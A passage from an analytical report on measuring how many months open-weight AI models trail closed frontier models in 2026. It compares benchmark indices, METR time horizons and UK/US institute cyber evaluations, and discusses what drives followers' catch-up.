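| Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview | 24 February | 12.4 |
| Anthropic launches Mythos Preview | 7 April | 11.0 |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 8.9 |

The time before release can be even longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, as they suppose, 114 days passed before Fable 5's release. Leaders could use those months to settle a norm before anyone outside has seen the capability.

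The lag also depends on which release date is used as the end point. Moonshot offered K3 as a service from 16 July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) says it posted the weights at the end of the month; the date was 27 July. For anyone who needed to run the model on their own machines, the lag was therefore 4.7 to 5.7 months rather than 4.4 to 5.3.

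Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as an open model to the day the open model's weights appeared. After that, the lag keeps growing until someone publishes better weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level on 1 September. By 3 December, with no better weights published, it was 93 days behind.

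The backward lag therefore follows a sawtooth pattern over time, rising by one day every day and dropping when a better open model comes out. Suppose a follower publishes a model every 120 days and is always 64 days behind when it does. The lag then climbs from 64 days to 184 before each drop, and averages 124. News reports use figures from release day, when the lag is at its lowest.

Raschka's other release-day figures range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026, including 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Ergo's figure measures how far behind the best American open model is. It doesn't affect what buyers anywhere can download, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available.

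### Epoch's average over many days

Epoch AI avoids the problem of release days by averaging the lag over every day of a period. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months and 7 ECI points since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and 8 points.

For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open model beats the closed one in at least 5% of these runs, Epoch counts the open model as having caught up.

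The 5% rule is lenient. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). On these scores, K2.6 was 153 days behind Gemini 3 Pro at release. But each score is uncertain by several points, so under the rule K2.6 might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model. A model with few test results can also get a shorter lag under this rule, because its score is more uncertain.

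Epoch reports that the average lag rises from four months to six if the open model's score must actually be higher. Six months also fits better with the 8-point gap. Epoch compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### CAISI's estimates and the dispute over them

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, at roughly the level of GPT-5. CAISI noted that the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

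DeepSeek did not claim to be only two months behind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), its technical paper puts V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. The real disagreement is therefore between three to six months and eight. CAISI's scores show where it comes from:

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
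|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
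| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model matched or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but was well behind on three benchmarks. CAISI weights the five fields equally, and two of them, abstract reasoning and cyber, have only one benchmark each. DeepSeek's model did badly on both, so those two results greatly affect its overall score. CAISI also estimated the cyber score from only some of the tasks. A critic could add that CAISI built two of the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek's model did worst, and that it keeps one of them private, so outsiders can't check it. CAISI is also part of a government that restricts chip exports to China and may prefer to hear that China is behind.

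CAISI has good answers to some of these concerns. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it ran all the models with the same harness and the same limits on how much text they could process. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. The five fields may not deserve equal weight, but no other weighting is obviously right. An estimate of eight months is reasonable for a buyer whose work resembles PortBench, where the agent rewrites a program in another programming language, but much too long for one who needs competition mathematics.

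CAISI found a shorter lag for the next Chinese model it tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then less than three weeks old. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

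A change of tests probably explains some, perhaps most, of the two months that Chinese developers appeared to gain on the leaders between April and June. The 15 benchmarks behind the GLM-5.2 estimate no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's worst results. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on every mathematics, science and software benchmark that CAISI lists for both, and was slightly behind it on PortBench.

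### The view that China has caught up

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in *China has caught up in frontier AI* that China's earlier lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Flanders-China quotes him in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, and Shen (2026) reported the same estimate in the South China Morning Post article *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Axios went further in its 2026 headline, *China just erased America's AI lead*.

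Fedasiuk was right on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so the lag was five to seven weeks. Moonshot's own results were consistent with this ranking. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12.

But Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks included no tests of serious mathematics, long documents or cyber skills, and 24 of the 35 covered vision or agent tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing institutes, also found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi weighed the benchmarks against other evidence and judged the model at least four months behind,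 with a median guess of six.

| Method | Lag of Kimi K3 in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, adjacent models (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines (scaling01) | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, from weights release (Raschka) | 3.1 |
| ECI, adjacent models (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines (scaling01) | 6.1 |
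| Overall judgement (thezvi) | At least 4, median 6 |

Axios itself noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer systems coming that could restore some of their lead. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than seven weeks after K3's announcement. In July, China's best model was about as useful as recent American ones for common coding and agent work. China had caught up in that sense, but the evidence doesn't support the broader claim that the leaders had no lead left.

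### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmark has the largest effect on the measured lag. K3's lag by adjacent models is more than three times as long on the ECI as on the Artificial Analysis index, although scaling01 used the same rule and date for both. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) applied one method to 18 benchmarks and found that the lag varied between them and averaged just under five months.

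Public benchmarks also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Test questions or close copies of them can get into a model's training data, which is called contamination. Developers can also train on tasks of the same type as a well-known benchmark, which raises the score more than it raises ability at real work. Both happen less easily when the questions are private. Across 17 benchmarks, in results from soon after the release of DeepSeek V4, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. These figures are based on how long it took an open model to reach each score, such as 50% or 55%, after the first closed model did.

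DeepSeek's software results fit this pattern. DeepSeek was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on the private PortBench. Leading developers may also do some training on public tests, but Epoch says developers of open-weight models seem to do it more aggressively.

Private benchmarks can overstate how far behind Chinese models are. Benchmark owners often run these models through outside hosting companies so that the developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoids this problem by downloading the weights and running the models on its own servers.

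The test set-up also affects the measured gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Limits on how much text a model may process lower the scores of models that think at length, such as K3, which typically needs much more text than Fable 5. In its capability tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to measure what the leading models can do, but it may overstate what ordinary customers get from them in fields such as cyber, where the public versions refuse some work.

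Every estimate of the lag based on public releases is too short because it leaves out unreleased models. Epoch, for example, can include only models with enough public test results. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. Followers may also have unreleased models, but they have less reason to wait because releasing early attracts attention.

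### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. They divide the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agents, choose benchmarks for each, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it 8.5 months later. They give two figures for the agentic era, 4.8 months for Kimi K2.6 to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six months for GLM-5.2 to pass GPT-5.2.

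These are completed forward lags, which makes them more useful for timing a norm than most estimates. The halving is less convincing, because the fall from 8.5 months to six is less than a third, and there have been only three eras, each with its own tests and choice of opening model. Cloutier and colleagues also rank K3 above Fable 5 on their agentic benchmarks, yet still prefer Fable for their daily work.

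Other series show no decline. Epoch's average lag rose slightly, from three months to four. Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks was almost flat for the whole period, although he found that the lag on the main Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024 and would reach zero on 3 December 2026 if the trend continued. On that date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on the related Progress Index.

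Mozilla says the gap resets with every release cycle. On 1 September it was five points on the ECI, compared with Epoch's average of eight earlier in the year. The gap varies within each cycle by about as much as any trend these series could show, so two or three good months for either side are weak evidence of a trend. The safest reading is that the general lag stayed at about three to eight months through 2026, depending on the method.

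### Choosing an estimate

Leaders who have just trained a model with a new capability and want to agree on a norm for it need to know the forward lag, counted from when they start using the model internally. Completed cases are a better guide to this than trend lines, and they suggest five or six months from public release, plus however long the leaders had the model to themselves. For Mythos Preview and Fable 5, that private period was at least three and a half months, if scaling01 is right that Fable 5 is a smaller version of the same model. The leaders would then have had eight or nine months in total. Leaders who start talking only after the public release have five or six months.

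To work out how far behind today's downloadable models are, a government can take the backward lag measured from the release of the weights and add the days since that release. On 3 December, the total was about three months on Raschka's scale. It would probably be longer on the ECI, because the ECI also gave a longer lag for K3.

A company deciding whether a follower's agent can replace a leader's should prefer private benchmarks and, if it can afford one, its own trial. It should also look for results in its own field, because the lag varies. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cyber than Epoch's general average, while Mozilla's fit to tests of long tasks gives a lag of 4.4 months.

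Measurements can show whether followers are gaining only if the method stays the same from one to the next. Epoch's daily average is the most consistent, although its lenient matching rule makes it underestimate how far behind followers are. CAISI's estimates would be more useful for tracking change if it recalculated the old ones whenever it changed its benchmarks.

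## Measuring the lag on long autonomous tasks

Many of the tests behind the general estimate of a three-to-eight-month lag use tasks that a model finishes quickly, such as exam questions and small programming problems. Autonomy norms are mostly about agents that work for hours with nobody checking them. If followers are further behind on that kind of work, the leaders have longer to set a norm than the general estimate suggests.

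### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task, based on how long human experts take, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

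For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the agent six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time t:

p(t) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here σ is the same function as in the item response model, H is the 50% time horizon, meaning the task length t at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and H is eight hours, the agent succeeds on 73% of four-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks, and its 80% time horizon is about three hours.

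A buyer who removes the human reviewer will usually want a success rate well above 50%. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

The average also doesn't show how predictable an agent can be on a particular job. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that needs the same job done every day can test whether the agent does it reliably, and may drop supervision for that job long before the agent is reliable in general.

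### Why a time horizon is not a running time

An agent's two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they would take a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

They also come from people new to the task. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone who already knew the company's code. Real jobs also tend to involve other people and results that no program can score, and agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole.

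METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. The online shop could therefore leave an agent with a time horizon of only a few minutes to answer customer emails unsupervised for weeks. A norm that applied only to agents above a certain time horizon would not cover that agent, even if it sent thousands of messages that nobody had approved.

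### Why results above 16 hours are unreliable

On 8 May 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the current set has 228 tasks, of which 31 should take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data.

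The results were already imprecise below 16 hours. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes, a more than fourfold range.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, updated its findings on how well public models can help with AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly at work that a program can check but were weaker at work that needed judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. For the research norm, this means that the lag could be short in coding but longer in choosing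 which questions to study.

### Which open-weight models METR has measured

METR has measured few open-weight models. Its log of updates up to May 2026 names these:

| Added to METR's results | Open-weight models |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking |

From December 2025 to May 2026, METR added only closed models to its log, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The log therefore has no result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that came out in April.

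METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Testing open-weight models also takes extra work, because METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the private test questions.

### Mozilla's estimate from METR's data

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. In its fit, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and that of open models every 3.9. Closed models therefore complete 4.4/5.5, or 0.8, of a doubling during the lag, which makes their horizon longer by a factor of

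2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. Dividing that by 1.74 gives about seven hours for the best open model, but this figure is inferred from the estimated lag, not measured in a test.

A 1.74-fold difference has a moderate effect on success rates. With β at 1, an open model would succeed on 31% of tasks at a length where the closed model succeeds on 50%. On shorter tasks, where the closed model succeeds 90% of the time, the open model would succeed 80% of the time. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so Mozilla's summary that either model does the job below eight hours and neither does above 12 is too simple.

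The forward lag in this fit is only 3.1 months, because the open models need 0.8 of a doubling to reach the closed models' current level and each doubling takes them 3.9 months. The gap itself closes more slowly, because the closed models keep improving. Each month the open models gain

1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings

on the closed ones. At that rate, the gap of 0.8 would disappear in 10.7 months, or about 11.

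### Why the 11-month forecast is weak

The forecast depends on a small difference between two growth rates, so a small error in either changes it a lot. The table keeps the starting ratio at 1.74 and varies the doubling times:

| Assumption | Open models double every | Closed models double every | Months until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's fit | 3.9 months | 5.5 months | 11 |
| Both rates 10% further apart | 3.51 months | 6.05 months | 7 |
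| Both rates 10% closer together | 4.29 months | 4.95 months | 26 |
| METR's frontier trend since 2023 | 3.9 months | 4.3 months | 34 |
| METR's frontier trend since 2024 | 3.9 months | 2.9 months | Never; the gap grows |

The last two rows use METR's own doubling times for the frontier, 131 and 89 days. Both are shorter than the 5.5 months in Mozilla's fit, which Mozilla describes as a simplified reproduction. Changing the starting year is therefore enough to turn a forecast of parity within a year into a forecast of a growing lead.

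Measurement error in the task lengths affects the growth rates less than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift open and closed models in the same direction and leave most of the ratio between them intact. But METR's log has too few open models to estimate their growth rate precisely, even if each one is measured well.

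The same multiple of task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Open models passed through the easy range later than closed ones. If Mozilla's trend for open models includes the period when they did so, it may overstate how fast they will improve on tasks that take most of a day.

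The forecast also implies that open models would overtake closed ones in the twelfth month and then pull away. This seems unlikely if followers move fast partly by copying what leaders have shown to work. The estimated lag of 4.4 months is more credible than the forecast because it is close to the four-month average that Epoch AI found on general tests. The estimate doesn't suggest that followers are much further behind on long software tasks.

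### Cyber tests of short and long tasks

Researchers have compared leaders and followers on long autonomous tasks most thoroughly in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests narrow skills on separate tasks and whether an agent can complete an entire attack on a simulated company network.

One of these networks, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it, which is longer than METR could reliably measure with its May 2026 tasks. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an agent that finishes it could still fail against a well-protected company.

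AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for two open-weight models in July 2026. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

Both models did worse on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and had never been at the cyber frontier. DeepSeek's lag was therefore longer than seven months. AISI found broadly similar results on its other networks but treats them as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks.

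The difference between GLM-5.2's four-month lag on short tasks and its lag of nearly seven months on the network is also less precise than it looks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on the network. These were consecutive versions of the same model, released less than three months apart, so the extra lag is one step in Anthropic's release schedule. AISI could not have measured a smaller difference by matching GLM-5.2 to Opus models.

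### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, on the same network. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole network once, while the two best closed models had done so six and seven times.

TechInformed, a trade publication, notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 may therefore have done much less than 60% (17/28.5) of the work that the leaders did, so we can't conclude from the step counts that K3 had 60% of their ability.

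The step counts also make K3 look further behind in time than it was. In AISI's tests that spring, Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. K3's average falls between them, so by the matching method its backward lag was a fairly short three to five months when Moonshot announced it. The 11.5-step gap to the current leaders is wide because they had improved very quickly since April.

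Followers later took four to five months to cover part of that distance. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared the two models on three new networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service four months later, in October, and published its weights in November. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July while the capability available to anyone had risen.

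On Raschka's general scale, the same model was 64 days behind, about half the lag that results on AISI's networks suggest. That scale tends to give shorter lags than others, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of task length.

### Epoch's cyber estimate

Epoch AI combines results from many cyber tests into one index. According to Barry, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index and matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

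| Test | Follower | Closest leaders | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 3 to 5 |
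| Epoch, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of spring 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 |

Epoch's estimate doesn't isolate the effect of long tasks, because the index covers cyber skill as a whole. Ho (2026) points out in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that tests on which most models score nearly full marks can hide large differences between them. Models are less likely to score that high on long tasks, so some of the extra lag on these tasks may come from their difficulty rather than their length, and equally difficult short tasks might show it too.

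### PortBench

PortBench, CAISI's benchmark for rewriting programs, tests longer tasks in ordinary software engineering. CAISI allowed twice as much text on it as on SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent fixes one reported problem in existing code.

GPT-5.5 was only 7 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified (81% to 74%), but 34 points ahead on PortBench (78% to 44%). Its odds of success were 1.5 times DeepSeek's on SWE-Bench Verified and 4.5 times on PortBench, so the difference between the benchmarks is not just because gaps in percentage points can shrink near the maximum score. On PortBench, DeepSeek's largest model barely beat GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model that scored 41%.

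These scores give only a lower limit for the lag in months. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 60% on PortBench in February, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight coding model, scored 42% when it came out in June. It was therefore more than four months behind, and possibly much more. The gap is wider than on SWE-Bench Verified, which could be because the tasks are longer or because followers trained on public tests. CAISI's results can't separate these two explanations.

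### Why long tasks do not automatically mean a longer lag

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose the leader's agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the follower's 98%, and one mistake ruins the task. A buyer would hardly notice the difference on a single step, but over 32 steps the leader's agent finishes 72% of tasks and the follower's 52%. Over 100 steps, the figures are 37% and 13%.

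This makes the follower's product noticeably worse and can keep some buyers with the leader, but it does not lengthen the lag in months. If the leader's model of four months ago also got 98% of steps right, it would have finished 52% of the 32-step tasks too, so the follower would be four months behind on both short and long tasks.

If the lag really is longer on long tasks, something else must explain it. Followers may lose track of earlier work or recover badly from mistakes. Or the tests may have used harnesses and settings that suited followers less well than leaders.

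### The case that followers lack endurance

GLM-5.2's run through AISI's network is consistent with trouble sustaining long tasks. The model reached step 7 using slightly less text than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Its good start makes a general fault in the test set-up less likely. But AISI says it cannot tell from the results whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep going.

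Tests by the security company Irregular provide similar evidence. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 often finished the early stages of a challenge but didn't solve any challenge in the set. K3 was substantially more reliable over long attacks because it kept track of its progress and recovered when an approach failed. Poor endurance may have held back the earlier open models. If so, Moonshot had reduced this weakness within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, which would be consistent with K3's shorter lag on the network.

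K3's remaining weakness looks more like a lack of skill. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that start from a known software flaw, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the best models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. These tasks don't require the agent to get through a whole network first, so endurance alone probably doesn't explain the result. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model trained that way could lack a skill that the stronger model rarely showed.

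### The case that tests understate followers

AISI thinks its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune the tests to get the best out of them. A harness can make a larger difference. Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder software, but a good harness closed most of the gap. One of them, GLM-5.1, matched Opus throughout. It shares its base model with GLM-5, so Z.ai achieved the improvement over GLM-5 through later training. Iozzo tested bug-finding, which usually takes less sustained work than getting through a network.

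METR's experience suggests that switching between two general-purpose set-ups matters less. When METR replaced its testing software, it compared the old and new versions on the same models. On the original tasks, two of five models did significantly better with the old version. On the newer tasks, the three models it compared had almost the same horizons with both versions, such as 116 and 119 minutes for OpenAI's o3. But all of these models were closed, and METR wasn't comparing a basic harness with one that a developer had built for its own model.

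CAISI uses the same harness for every model, which prevents an evaluator from favouring one side, but the harness may still suit some models better than others. A buyer can pick the harness that works best with a particular follower's model, so the lag a buyer experiences may be shorter than the one CAISI measures.

The evidence favours a mixture of these explanations. Poor endurance best explains the early open-weight models' lag, though a weak set-up probably accounts for a modest part of it, and K3 also lacked some advanced skills. No published result measures how much each factor contributes. K3.1 Pro is four to five months behind on AISI's newest networks, so the extra lag on long tasks may already have shrunk to a month or less.

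### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An evaluator could start the follower's model halfway through a long task, with the earlier steps complete and clearly recorded. If the model then finished the task, its earlier failure was probably due to the task's length. If it stopped at the same step as before, it probably lacks a skill that step requires.

To test the set-up, the evaluator could run the follower and an older leading model of similar ability in two harnesses, the standard one and the best available for each model. If the follower gains much more than the leader from the better harness, the standard one put it at a disadvantage. The evaluator should also raise the limit on text, since a model that keeps making progress with a higher limit had not stalled at the lower one. Each combination would need many runs, because ten attempts leave a wide margin of error.

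The cause of the longer lag on autonomous work affects how long the leaders can rely on it. If followers' models lack endurance or skill, they need more training, which takes computing power and time. If only the harness limits them, anyone who has downloaded the weights can build a better harness, and the extra months of lag could disappear without a new model.

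## Why followers catch up and what slows them

Projecting the three-to-eight-month lag of 2026 into 2027 requires knowing what caused it. Some causes, such as cheaper training, would keep helping followers for years. Others depend on decisions the leaders can change within weeks, such as whether to sell access to their best model.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability cost the leader C operations, a developer that trains its model t months later needs

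C / 6^(t/12)

After four months the follower needs 1.8 times less compute than the leader did, after eight months 3.3 times less, and after twelve months 6 times less. The same formula gives the waiting time for a follower that has only 1/k of the leader's compute:

t = 12 × ln k / ln 6

A follower with half the leader's compute waits a little under five months, and one with a tenth waits just over 15. If the follower's own budget also doubles every year, the 6 in the formula becomes 12, and the follower with a tenth of the compute waits 11 months. Falling costs alone would produce a lag of three months for a follower with roughly 64% of the leader's training compute and eight months for one with roughly 30%. A follower that has much less compute but still catches up within eight months must be getting help from somewhere else.

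The leaders also think that algorithms have mattered more than size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure includes the later stages of training, and a commenter added that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

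If frontier models take less compute to train than outsiders assumed, more followers have enough to match them. But Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer has to run many experiments to find a better algorithm, and the compute total for the final training run doesn't include those experiments.

The sixfold rate is also an estimate for the whole field, and some followers will improve more slowly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model design made it another 3.7 times as efficient, a combined gain of 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a follower would need 11 months instead of four to make up a 1.8-fold disadvantage. Their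 runs used at most 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of 10^26, and covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

Scale may explain part of the difference. Many algorithmic improvements do little for small training runs but much more for large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains this with invented numbers, in which a design that saves 10% on a run of 10^20 operations might make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Moonshot, which trains models with trillions of parameters, probably gets most of this benefit, while a university or a small company would not.

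### Proof that something works, published methods and staff

Costs fall only for developers that know the better methods. The easiest thing for a follower to learn is that a method exists. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI's release had already shown that training a model to reason would pay off, so DeepSeek could skip many of the experiments OpenAI had needed to find that out.

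Followers also learn from one another. Attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others, takes a great deal of computation on long documents, and DeepSeek developed a version that needs less. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.2 with this version and added a method that cuts the operations per piece of text by a factor of 2.9 on the longest inputs. A follower that publishes its weights and methods saves other followers from repeating that work. Leaders benefit too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

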